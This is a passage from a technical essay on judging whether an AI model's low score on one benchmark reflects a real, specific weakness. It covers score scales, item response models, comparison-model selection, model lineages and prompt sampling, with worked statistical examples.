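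For AI models, the equivalent is to choose questions using only the comparison models' answers. If the evaluator also used M's answers, dropping the questions from B that M did worst on would help to hide the weakness the test is meant to detect. The evaluator should also check the match on comparison models that weren't used to choose the questions, because some questions will have looked easy or hard by chance.

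Matching two tests on difficulty can change what they measure. Suppose test B covers laboratory planning and most of its questions are much harder than those in test A. The evaluator could keep only B's easiest questions, but those may test basic facts instead of planning. The comparison would then be fairer, but B would no longer measure the capability the evaluator wanted to study.

An item response model is an alternative that keeps all the questions. It estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Truong and colleagues show that the simplest kind, the Rasch model, follows from an assumption behind most benchmark reports, which is that an AI model's total score contains all the information its answers provide about its ability. Other versions add a number for how sharply each question separates strong from weak AI models,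 and another for the chance of guessing correctly.

With only twenty comparison models, these methods can't estimate two or three numbers for every question with much precision. The Rasch model gives no finite ability estimate for an AI model that gets every question right or every question wrong. The usual versions of these methods also assume that once we know a model's ability, its answer to one question doesn't help predict its answer to another. Hardy and colleagues found that benchmark questions violate this assumption. If several questions share the same trick, a model that misses the trick will fail them all, and the test contains less independent evidence than its length suggests.

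### Ceilings, floors and marking rules

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that many models score close to 100%. *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition* treats ceilings and floors as losses of discriminating power, because they squeeze different levels of ability into a narrow range of scores. If A has a ceiling, a model can lose considerable ability and still score in the normal range on A while its score on B drops sharply, which looks like a classical dissociation.

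A floor on B, by contrast, can hide a real weakness. Suppose the comparison models average 4% on a very hard test, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A model that gets nothing right is only 1.3 standard deviations below average, so no model can count as abnormally low. A developer who completely removed the tested skill could not use this test to demonstrate the removal.

Guessing raises the floor. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing will average 25%. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is:

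expected score = 25% + 75% × k

A model that knows 40% of the answers would score 40% on a test with written answers and 55% on a four-option multiple-choice version, where it can guess the rest. If its knowledge falls to 10%, it loses 30 points on the first test and only 22.5 on the second. So if A and B are tested in different formats, the same loss of knowledge in both can look uneven. Evaluators can correct the scores for guessing, but this doesn't remove the noise that guessing adds. On 100 four-option questions, pure guessing produces scores with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The correction also assumes blind guessing, whereas a model with partial knowledge may rule out two options and do better than chance.

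All-or-nothing marking can exaggerate a difference. Suppose B consists of ten-step tasks and gives a mark only if every step is correct. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will complete 60% of the tasks. If its accuracy falls to 90%, it will complete only 35%. If A gives a mark for each step, the same change lowers the model's score by 5 points on A and 25 on B.

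Mistakes in the answer key matter most when models score near the maximum. Truong and colleagues report that about 5% of the questions in the mathematics test GSM8K are invalid. The language model DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score in the comparison before other researchers revised the test, and the second-highest afterwards. When strong models get nearly all the valid questions right, their ranking can depend largely on how they answer the invalid ones. Someone who compared the original result with DeepSeek-R1's scores on other tests could have mistaken flawed questions for a weakness in mathematics.

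### When a change of scale removes the gap

Suppose a developer compresses a model to run on cheaper computers. Its score falls from 95% to 85% on A and from 60% to 31% on B. Compression seems to have damaged B almost three times as much as A, since B fell by 29 points and A by 10.

Measured in odds, the two falls are equal. The odds of a correct answer drop from 19:1 to about 5.7:1 on A and from 1.5:1 to about 0.45:1 on B, a factor of about 3.3 in each case, or 1.2 in log odds. Under the Rasch model, a drop of 1.2 in a single ability would explain the whole pattern.

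The result reverses on a third scale, the ratio of error rates after and before compression. The error rate on A tripled, from 5% to 15%, while the error rate on B rose from 40% to 69%, which is less than double. Someone using this scale could therefore conclude that compression damaged A more.

Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one thing, such as compression, depends on another, such as which test the model takes. In *On Interpretation of Interactions* (1978), the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus argued that many interactions in memory research were uninterpretable because researchers measured the percentage of items people remembered, while their theories were about an underlying quantity such as memory strength. Without knowing how the two were related, researchers couldn't tell whether an interaction in the percentages also existed in the underlying quantity. An interaction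 is removable if some change of scale eliminates it while keeping all the scores in the same order.

The same question arises for any study that damages a model and compares two of its skills. For example, *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) compared compressed models' ability to use rare words with their ability to define them.

The best scale depends on the claim. A company that wants to know how many more customers will get wrong answers should look at percentages, which measure this directly. An evaluator who claims that compression harmed one capability more than another needs a reason to believe that equal steps on the chosen scale represent equal amounts of capability. Log odds meet that requirement if the Rasch model's assumptions about the questions and the AI models hold, which the evaluator has to check.

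Standardizing the scores doesn't solve the problem, because standardized percentages and standardized log odds can give different gaps. A sensible check is to convert all the models' scores to log odds, standardize them again and repeat the significance test. Scores of 0% or 100% have no finite log odds, so the evaluator has to adjust them first, for example by adding half a right answer and half a wrong answer to every model's results. If M's gap is significant on one scale but not the other, the evidence for a dissociation depends on the choice of scale.

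### Crossover interactions

Some interactions remain under any conversion that keeps the order of the scores on each test. One example is the crossover between M and N, the model with the opposite profile. M scored higher than N on A (81% against 60%) but lower on B (20% against 62%).

Shallice's requirement compares the two models on the same test because comparing each model's score on A with its own score on B would treat the two tests as if they shared a scale. Making either test easier could then change the result.

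Both differences also have to be statistically significant, and the differences between M and N aren't significant relative to the spread of the comparison models. Testing the models on more questions could establish that M beats N on A and N beats M on B, but it wouldn't show that such a pair of models is rare.

Even a well-established crossover may come from the way the evaluator asked the questions. Li and Ni compared two small language models on the 2,365 science questions in the ARC-Easy benchmark. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. Both differences were statistically significant. Llama's score dropped when the examples were placed directly before the question, but not when they were given as earlier turns in a conversation.

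Li and Ni found 16 reversals like this among 270 pairs of models on four benchmarks, and most of the reversals involved Llama-3.2-3B. If an evaluator had used no examples for A and two for B, the two models could have shown a crossover even if A and B contained identical questions. To avoid this, the evaluator should use the same format for both tests and check that the crossover appears in more than one format.

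### State-trace analysis

State-trace analysis, which the psychologist Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, extends the idea of a crossover to any number of models or versions of a model. The evaluator plots each one's score on A against its score on B and checks whether a single underlying variable could explain both scores. If one variable determines both, and having more of it never lowers either, the points must lie on a curve that never falls from left to right.

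In an invented example, a developer trains a model on two mixtures of data and tests it after small, medium and large amounts of training. The table gives two possible sets of results for B.

| Training data | Amount | Score on A | Score on B, first case | Score on B, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture 1 | Small | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Mixture 1 | Medium | 60% | 35% | 35% |
| Mixture 1 | Large | 80% | 60% | 60% |
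| Mixture 2 | Small | 50% | 28% | 45% |
| Mixture 2 | Medium | 70% | 47% | 62% |
| Mixture 2 | Large | 85% | 68% | 75% |

In the first case, sorting the six versions by their scores on A also sorts their scores on B (20, 28, 35, 47, 60 and 68). One variable, such as general capability, could explain all of these scores, and the two mixtures may differ only in how much of it they provide.

In the second case, the version with a small amount of mixture 2 scores 50% on A and 45% on B, while the version with a medium amount of mixture 1 scores 60% and 35%. The first version does worse on A but better on B, so no single variable of this kind could produce both results. Mixture 2 must have helped B in a way that it didn't help A. Since the method uses only the order of the scores, its result is the same for percentages, log odds or any other scale that preserves that order.

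The second case is also an example of Dunn and Kirsner's reversed association, because scores on A and B rise together with more training but move in opposite directions between the two versions just compared.

Measurement error can easily put two nearby points in the wrong order. Six versions form 15 pairs, so one reversed pair with a score difference of two or three points would be weak evidence against a single variable. The evaluator needs to test whether the points depart from a rising curve by more than error would explain. The method also needs conditions whose scores overlap. If every version trained on mixture 2 had beaten every version trained on mixture 1 on both tests, all the points could have fit one rising curve even if the mixtures had quite different effects.

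Two separate abilities will also produce a single curve if they improve together in every version the evaluator tests, so a single curve doesn't prove that there is only one ability. To find out whether the two can vary separately, the evaluator needs a condition that should affect one more than the other, such as extra training on tasks like those in B.

The psychologist Gregory Ashby argued in 2014 that even when the points in a state-trace plot don't fit one curve, researchers can't infer the number of underlying systems without further information. His reason was that a model of the mind can produce any kind of state-trace plot, whether one parameter varies or several do. In his view, the method therefore doesn't settle the debate over modules.

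It is not always safe to assume that more of the underlying variable never lowers an AI model's score. Hardy and colleagues found that as models get larger, they can improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another. Training a model to give longer explanations might likewise improve its mathematics while lowering its score on a test that accepts only one-word answers. If the benefit to mathematics levels off before the other score starts to fall, the plot will rise and then drop, even though the developer changed only one thing.

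## When the comparison models are not a random sample

Comparing M with 20 other models is informative only if those models are representative of ordinary models. In neuropsychology, control groups represent healthy adults, usually of about the patient's age and education. Volunteers are never a perfectly random sample of that population, but researchers can recruit more people from it. There is no equivalent population of healthy AI models, and an evaluator's comparison models are often just the ones that had published scores or were cheap to run.

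Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives three reasons to doubt that language models form a population in the statistical sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. The set of existing models changes so fast that a pattern found one year may not hold the next. And developers choose a model's size, which strongly affects its score on most tests, whereas people have no such setting. *Position* (2025) raises a related problem with giving models tests written for people. The designers of those tests chose and calibrated the questions on a defined human population, so the scores may not measure the same trait in a language model.

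Whether M is unusual can therefore depend on the comparison group. M could be ordinary among models released this year but very unusual among models built from the same base model.

### How closely real benchmarks are correlated

The invented example uses a correlation of 0.8 between A and B. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, has calculated the actual correlations among 17 benchmarks. It used rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models, because scores bunch together near the top of a benchmark. The median was 0.73 over all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A later paragraph on Epoch AI's page swaps the last two figures, but its newsletter about the analysis confirms that 0.79 is the figure for pairs in the same category.

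If we treat these as ordinary correlations and take the population's figures as known, M's gap of 2.0 would have a p-value of 0.002 at a correlation of 0.79 and 0.012 at 0.68. Large gaps are therefore somewhat more common between, say, coding and mathematics than between two coding tests, but they are rare in both cases.

Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and the correlations depend heavily on which models were tested. METR's Time Horizons covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models released that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and different benchmarks may well rank those models differently.

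Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to scores from many benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then the sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation, and all its listed weights were positive, so it looks like general capability.

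The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out office tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. An evaluator who compared one Claude model with a set of mostly OpenAI models might therefore find a significant gap, and then find much the same gap in the next Claude model.

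The essay considers two possible explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers improve them all at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The essay treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

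An evaluator should care which explanation is right. If A and B are correlated only because every company works on both, the correlation could drop as soon as some companies work on only one.

### One factor or eight

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to count the separate abilities behind language models' scores. They applied factor analysis, which, unlike principal component analysis, models only the variation that tests share, to 29 models' results on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly by conventional standards, and they attributed this to the small number of language models.

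Ilić and Gignac followed in 2024 with a study of 591 models on 12 tests. According to Kearns, they tried to group the tests by the abilities psychologists distinguish in people, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They settled on a general factor that explained 66% of the variation, plus a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

Later studies still disagree about the number of factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight, including long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgment. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, needed three components to describe the scores on a public leaderboard. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two were best for predicting missing scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability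 or Many?*, and Haznitrama and colleagues each found only one factor.

| Study | Models | Tests | Dimensions | How the study chose the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | Balance between fit and simplicity |
| Kearns | Large leaderboard sample | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of the variation |
| Jin and colleagues | 4,576 | 6 | 3 | 95% of the variation |
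| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* | 84 | 133 | 2 | Accuracy in predicting missing scores |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | Parallel analysis |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | Parallel analysis, with Kaiser's rule agreeing |

Part of the disagreement comes from the rules for deciding how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps any factor that explains more variation than one average test contributes, which with 44 tests is only 2.3% of the total. The rule would keep more than a dozen factors even from random numbers for 60 models and 44 tests. Maimon and colleagues report that the structure stayed stable when they changed the tasks and models, so their eight factors are not necessarily noise, but eight is a high estimate.

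Parallel analysis is stricter because it keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. With 96 models and 12 tests, a second factor has to explain roughly 13% of the variation to be kept. With 4,000 models and 19 tests, about 6% is enough. A minor but real ability can therefore count as a factor in a large study but be missed in a small one.

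The share of variation explained by the first component is also less informative than it looks. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, then:

first component's share = r + (1 − r) ÷ number of tests

For 12 tests with an average correlation of 0.79, as in Zhu's data, the formula gives 81%, close to the 79.4% Zhu reports. A large first component therefore mostly means that the average correlation is high, and the same correlation produces a larger share in studies with fewer tests.

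M's evaluator doesn't need to decide how many factors there are, because the gap test uses only the correlation between A and B. A single factor can leave out useful information. In Zhu's study, the formal rules kept only one factor, but three factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark withheld from the analysis slightly better with linear prediction methods, which were the most accurate. With methods based on decision trees, one factor did better.

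### Thirty models from three families

The entries on a public leaderboard are not independent. Hardy and colleagues point out that many are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so counting each as a separate observation exaggerates the precision of the results. Smaller sets of models have the same problem. Of the 29 models in the 2023 factor study, nine were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and eight came from the company Cohere. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) states that its 20 models, from seven families, are not independent samples from a single population.

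The intraclass correlation measures how much this matters. It is the share of the variation in scores that lies between lineages, as opposed to between models of the same lineage. For lineages of equal size, the number of independent models that would estimate the average equally well is:

effective number = number of models ÷ [1 + (models per lineage − 1) × intraclass correlation]

Suppose an evaluator has 30 checkpoints in three families of ten, with an intraclass correlation of 0.8. The effective sample size is 30 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 3.7. If the checkpoints within each family were identical, it would be 3.

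An evaluator who treats these 30 models as independent will be overconfident, because three families give little information about how much families differ. Crawford and Howell's test for a single low score would then flag about one in eight ordinary models from a new family as abnormally low, instead of one in twenty.

The effect on the gap can be much smaller. Suppose the families' average scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.95, while the deviations of individual models from their family averages have a correlation of only 0.2. The overall correlation is then:

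r = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8

This gives the gap its usual variance of 0.4, but only 0.08 of that lies between families. The intraclass correlation of the gap is therefore 0.08 ÷ 0.4, or 0.2, and the 30 checkpoints provide about as much information about gaps as 11 independent models would. The test of an unstandardized difference would have a false-alarm rate of 6 or 7% for models from new families. If families had strongly characteristic gaps, as the Claude models may, and the intraclass correlation of the gap were also 0.8, the rate would be about 18%. Evaluators should therefore estimate the intraclass correlation for the gap as well as for the scores.

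Studies of real models show that related models tend to behave alike, though they don't measure gaps between tests. *PhyloLM* (2024) arranged language models in a family tree based on how similar their outputs were. Distances between models predicted on average 48% of the variation in their benchmark performance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more correlated between models that shared a company or base architecture, or were similar in size. But the more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies, so picking one model per company does not guarantee independence.

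*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when models made rough numerical estimates, those from the same family were not distinguishably more alike in their errors than other pairs. Different models' errors were still correlated, with correlations ranging from 0.41 to 0.83 across four sets of questions.

A few unusual models can also create what looks like a separate ability. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models on multiple-choice questions and looked for patterns that overall skill didn't explain. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Most of what remained after Ali corrected for guessing came from that model and two pairs of near-duplicate models.

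The correlation can differ between model lineages. Jin and colleagues separately analyzed the fine-tuned versions of each of the eight most common base models on a leaderboard. The main components were almost the same for five but clearly different for the other three. A correlation calculated over the whole leaderboard might therefore be wrong for a model descended from one of those three.

### Scores that rise together

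Evaluators sometimes use checkpoints from a single training run as comparison models, because one run can supply dozens of them. But almost any two scores that improve during training will be correlated, even if the skills are unrelated.

Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints at equal intervals and tests each on Finnish spelling and chess openings. Both scores rise by an average of 5 percentage points per checkpoint, and each score also has independent random variation with a standard deviation of 3 points. Across the ten checkpoints, the correlation between spelling and chess is about 0.96. If we subtract the steady rise from each score, the remaining variation has zero correlation on average.

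These ten checkpoints would be a poor comparison group for a model from another developer, because they show only how the gap between the two scores varies within one training run. The standard deviation of that gap is only about 4.2 points, so a model 15 points weaker at chess than expected would be about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean. But models from different developers, trained on different data, may often differ by that much.

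Sets of released models show a similar trend, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that this raises the correlation between benchmarks whenever a study mixes old and new models. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. Removing the part of each score that release date could predict lowered the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to about 60%. Size has a comparable effect. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 among 19 reasoning tasks, which fell to 0.48 after adjusting for the models' parameter counts.

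### Models that companies chose to release

Suppose A and B are independent among all the models that companies train, but companies release only those whose combined score on the two is above average. Among the released models, the correlation between A and B will be about −0.47, because a model that is weak on A must be strong on B to be released.

We can derive the figure from the sum and the difference of the two scores. Each has a variance of 2, and for independent normal scores of equal variance, the sum and the difference are independent of each other. Keeping only the models with an above-average sum reduces the variance of the sum to 2 × (1 − 2/π), or 0.73, and leaves the variance of the difference at 2. The correlation between A and B is then:

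r = (variance of sum − variance of difference) ÷ (variance of sum + variance of difference) = (0.73 − 2) ÷ (0.73 + 2) = −0.47

If the correlation among all trained models is 0.8 instead of zero, the same rule lowers it to 0.53 among the released ones. An evaluator who saw only released models might conclude that the two capabilities are much less closely related than they are.

This kind of selection acts only on the sum of A and B, so it doesn't change how common any given raw difference between them is. Other selection rules do change that. If companies require a model to be above average on both A and B, they discard many models that are much better at one than the other. At an original correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the gap, measured in the original units, falls from 0.63 to 0.55. M's gap of 2.0 would then look like 3.6 standard deviations instead of 3.2. An internal model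 that didn't have to meet this requirement can seem exceptional only because similar models were never made public.

Developers can have the same effect on the data by not publishing poor scores. If most of them report B only for models that do well on it, the comparison group will contain few models with M's profile.

Filling in the missing scores can make this worse. Suppose half the comparison models have no score on B, and the evaluator gives each one the score predicted from its result on A. These models fit the prediction perfectly, so the apparent correlation rises from 0.8 to 0.88 and M's gap grows from 3.2 to 4.6 standard deviations. Epoch AI filled in missing scores for its component analysis using the results of similar models. This is reasonable for describing general patterns, but an evaluator who wants to know how often gaps occur should use only measured scores.

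But complete records can be hard to find. Zhu started with 548 model configurations, some of which were the same model at different reasoning settings. Only 96 of the 548 had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and Zhu limits the conclusions to those 96.

The evaluator can also introduce selection by choosing which version of M to test. Suppose a developer measures 20 checkpoints from the end of a run and reports the one with the largest gap in favor of A. If half the variance of the gap is error, and the error is independent across checkpoints, this choice adds about 0.8 to the gap on average. Roughly one ordinary model in five would then have a significant gap in favor of A, instead of one in forty. Choosing the checkpoint before measuring B avoids the problem, as long as the choice doesn't depend on an unusually high score on A.

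### A correlation borrowed from other models

Mixing weak and strong models raises the correlation between the two tests, but in the simplest case it doesn't distort the gap test. Suppose a model's score on each test is its general ability plus something specific to that test, general ability adds equally to both scores, and the specific parts vary by the same amount at every level of ability. A wider range of general ability then doesn't change the spread of the gaps, because general ability cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

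In an invented example, a model scores 12 points lower on B than expected. An evaluator can compare it with a narrow group of similar models or with a wide group that includes much weaker and much stronger ones.

| Source of the figures | Standard deviation on each test | r | Model's gap | Standard deviation of the gap | Gap ÷ its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow group only | 10 points | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
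| Wide group only | 22.4 points | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| Narrow group, with r from the wide group | 10 points | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 2.7 |

The wide group has a higher correlation, but its larger standard deviation shrinks the model's standardized gap in proportion, so the result is 1.2 for both groups, with a p-value of 0.23. In the last row, the evaluator standardizes the scores using the narrow group but takes the correlation from the wide one. The same 12-point gap then gives 2.7, with a p-value of 0.007.

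A published correlation based on hundreds of models may be accurate for those models but wrong for an evaluator's eight comparison models. Evaluators may use it anyway, because eight models are too few to estimate a correlation well. If no better figure is available, they should at least take the averages and standard deviations from the same published set.

Correlations can change sharply from one set of models to another. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on safety tests correlated with general capability. For one test of whether models comply with harmful requests, the correlation was −0.51 among base models, which had learned only to continue text, and 0.08 among models trained to chat. For a test of social stereotypes, it was −0.32 among base models and 0.18 among chat models. Ren and colleagues warn that the results depend on the set of models,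 and that including many derivatives of one model can skew them.

Krakauer divided language models into periods and compared their scores on four benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.90 for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 0.43 for four models from September 2024 onward. Krakauer attributes the drop to the arrival of models that specialize in reasoning. With only four models, even a single correlation of 0.43 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.9 to 0.98, so the figures don't establish that capabilities have become less correlated. They are still a good reason not to judge a new model by a correlation calculated from old ones.

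The assumptions behind the table can also fail. Suppose B improves twice as fast as A as general ability rises. For a model of average general ability with a shortfall only on B, moving from the narrow group to the wide one would then lower the result only from 1.2 to about 1.06. It matters more if weak and strong models have gaps of different sizes. Very weak models may all score near zero on both tests and so have almost no gaps. Adding them makes gaps look rarer than they are among models that can do some of the tasks. Plotting gap size against general capability would reveal this.

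### What the remedies can and can't fix

The simplest response to shared lineages is to keep one model from each. The evaluator should choose that model by a rule that ignores the scores on A and B, such as taking the most recent release. This works well if there are many lineages. Maimon and colleagues' 60 models came from 24 families, which would leave 24 comparison models. Three families would leave only three, and the tested model would then have to score 3.4 standard deviations below average to count as abnormally low, compared with 1.8 when there are 20 independent models.

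A statistical model with family effects keeps all the data. It treats each score as a family average plus an individual deviation, and estimates how much each varies. Hardy and colleagues estimated similar effects for the people and organizations that submitted models to a leaderboard. Differences between these contributors accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, compared with 4% for the models' architecture.

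Linguists face the same problem because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) estimated the correlation between two grammatical features, both across language families and within them. The features were clearly correlated across families. Within families the best estimate was 0.50, but the plausible range ran from −0.67 to 0.98, which is too wide to show whether the features are also correlated among related languages.

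If M is a new fine-tuned version of a familiar base model, the evaluator should look at how gaps vary among its siblings. If M comes from a new developer, the evaluator should also consider how gaps vary between families. In the earlier example, with correlations of 0.95 between families and 0.2 within them, most of the variation in gaps was among siblings. Comparing only the family averages would have made ordinary gaps look less than half as large as they are.

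Cluster resampling measures uncertainty without a detailed statistical model. It repeatedly draws whole families of AI models at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the averages, standard deviations and correlation each time. Drawing individual models instead would treat models from the same family as independent. Cluster resampling can't make up for a lack of families, however. With three families, there are only 27 equally likely ordered draws, and one in nine of them contains the same family three times.

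Detrending removes the part of each score that training time or release date predicts. Adjusting for scale removes the part that size or training compute predicts, as in the covariate test described earlier. The evaluator must apply the same adjustment to M. Both methods also remove some real progress, because newer and larger models are more capable. Zhu makes this point about dates and treats the detrended scores as what the benchmarks measure beyond what the date predicts. Comparing adjusted scores is often right for a claim about M's profile, but not for a claim that M lacks a dangerous skill.

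Detrending also doesn't remove the similarity between neighboring checkpoints that comes from their shared training history. Even without the steady rise, 100 checkpoints from one run contain much less information than 100 separate models.

Developers can better find out how much a result depends on chance by training the same design several times with different random seeds. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and often the order of its training data. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained three kinds of small language model with six seeds each. After the first 80 training steps, the correlations between the models' word probabilities were at least 0.93 at every step, even between different kinds of model.

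If benchmark scores behaved the same way, models trained from different seeds would score very similarly, and even a small gap would stand out. But Michaelov and colleagues compared predictions of individual words, and scores on difficult tasks may vary more from seed to seed. Comparing M with models trained from other seeds also tests only whether M is unusual for its recipe. The recipe itself may produce a gap that no other developer's models have, and detecting that would require a comparison with other developers' released models.

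### What the p-value means without random sampling

The 20 comparison models are not a random sample, so M's p-value of 0.009 doesn't describe a definite population. It still has a meaning if the evaluator assumes that M and the comparison models are exchangeable, which means that before anyone saw the scores, nothing made M more likely than any other model to have the largest gap. Under that assumption, the chance that M has the largest of the 21 gaps is 1 in 21, or 4.8%, whether or not the scores are normally distributed.

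Each of the faults described above violates exchangeability. M is not exchangeable with the comparison models if it is much newer, if it is the only member of its lineage, or if the evaluator picked it because of its scores. No formula can detect this from the scores alone, so anyone who reports the p-value should say how the evaluator chose M and the comparison models.

Sometimes the comparison models are the whole group of interest, such as every model above a certain size released in 2026. Then there is no wider population to make inferences about. "M has the largest gap of the 21" is a fact about those models, and the p-value is a convenient way to express how far M is from the rest.

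Developers can also randomize the choice of model themselves. Suppose a developer trains 21 models from one recipe with different seeds, chooses one by lottery and tries to remove skill B from it. If the removal has no effect, the chosen model has a 1 in 21 chance of having the largest gap in favor of A. That probability is exact because it comes from the lottery, not from an assumption about how models vary. Training 21 frontier models would be far too expensive, but a developer could use small models, or start from one base model and repeat only the final stage of training.

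## When the prompts are not a random sample

M's score of 20% on B comes from one particular set of questions, but the claim that M is weak at capability B covers many more, including some that nobody has written yet. The claim generalizes over prompts as well as models, so the evaluator's prompt set (the particular questions or tasks in a test) can be as misleading as a badly chosen group of comparison models. The statistics tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* makes the same point about psychology experiments, where researchers often want their conclusions to hold for other stimuli of the same kind.

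### Clark's argument

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark accused researchers who study language of a "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". A typical study might compare how fast people recognize 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The researchers would allow for the chance that other people might respond differently, but not that other nouns and verbs might give different results. They treated participants as a random effect, meaning a sample from a larger population, and words as a fixed effect, as if no other words mattered. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) summarize the objection in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*. Words have idiosyncrasies just as people do, and all the responses to one word share its idiosyncrasies, so they are not independent.

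Testing more participants makes the mistake worse. If the participants are AI models, an evaluator might draw two sets of ten prompts at random from one pool, where prompt difficulty has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The sets' average difficulties will typically differ by about 9 points (20 × √(2/10)), even though both sets measure the same thing. If the difference between a model's two scores has a standard deviation of 15 points across models, testing 1,000 models will measure the average difference to within about half a point. That difference will then be statistically significant about 92% of the time in a test that treats the prompts as fixed.

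Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that in extreme cases the false-alarm rate was at least ten times what it should have been.

Clark recommended a statistic called min F′. It combines F1, which compares an effect with its variation across participants, and F2, which compares it with the variation across words:

min F′ = (F1 × F2) ÷ (F1 + F2)

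Many researchers instead accepted a result if F1 and F2 were each significant. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, show that this rule is biased towards finding effects. For example, with 20 participants and 40 words, an F1 of 8 and an F2 of 6 are both significant, but min F′ is 3.4, below the value of about 4.0 needed for significance.

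### When the prompts cover the whole domain

Some psychologists replied that the words in an experiment are not always a sample. An experiment may use nearly every word that meets its requirements, or the researchers may care only about the words they tested. The same is true of some AI tests. A test of one-digit addition can include all 100 sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, so there are no others to generalize to. Someone writing a medical test may choose questions to cover every topic on a syllabus rather than draw them at random.

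This reply is right about claims that go no further than the test. But if the conclusion should also hold for other prompts, an evaluator can treat the prompts as a random effect even though they weren't drawn at random. A syllabus may have a fixed list of topics, but the questions on each topic are only a few of those the author could have written. Even the complete set of one-digit sums usually appears in a single wording, and a model that can complete "7 + 5 =" may fail when the same sum is part of a story about apples.

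### Which part of a score shows a dissociation

When every model answers every prompt, statisticians call the design crossed. They can then treat each result as a sum of separate effects:

score of a model on a prompt = average score on the test + model's general strength + model's specific strength on that test + easiness of the prompt + model's fit with the prompt + run-to-run noise

If answers are simply right or wrong, the same sum can predict the log odds of a correct answer.

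A dissociation claim is about the model's specific strength on each test, which statisticians call the model-by-test interaction. Barr and colleagues give an invented example with people. On average, participants recognize one type of word 40 milliseconds faster than another, but for one participant the difference is 134 milliseconds. Only the 94 milliseconds beyond the average are specific to that participant.

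The easiness of the prompts doesn't affect M's gap because the comparison models answered the same prompts, but quirks in how M responds to those prompts can. For example, M may happen to misread a phrase that appears in many of B's questions, which would lower its score on B even if it isn't weak in the capability. The p-value of 0.009 already allows for such luck, but it doesn't measure how much of M's gap would remain with new prompts.

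In their simulations, Barr and colleagues found very high false-alarm rates when an analysis left out an interaction by allowing people to differ in overall speed but assuming that the experiment affected all of them equally. An evaluator who claims that models in general are better at A than at B would make the same mistake by ignoring that the difference varies between models.

### One hundred prompts from ten templates

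The number of prompts can greatly exaggerate the amount of evidence. Take a model that scores 80% on A and 60% on B, with 100 prompts in each test. If the prompts are independent, the difference divided by its standard error is:

z = (0.80 − 0.60) ÷ √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100) = 0.20 ÷ 0.063 = 3.2

The p-value is 0.0016. This compares only the model's raw scores, so it would not establish a dissociation even if it were correct.

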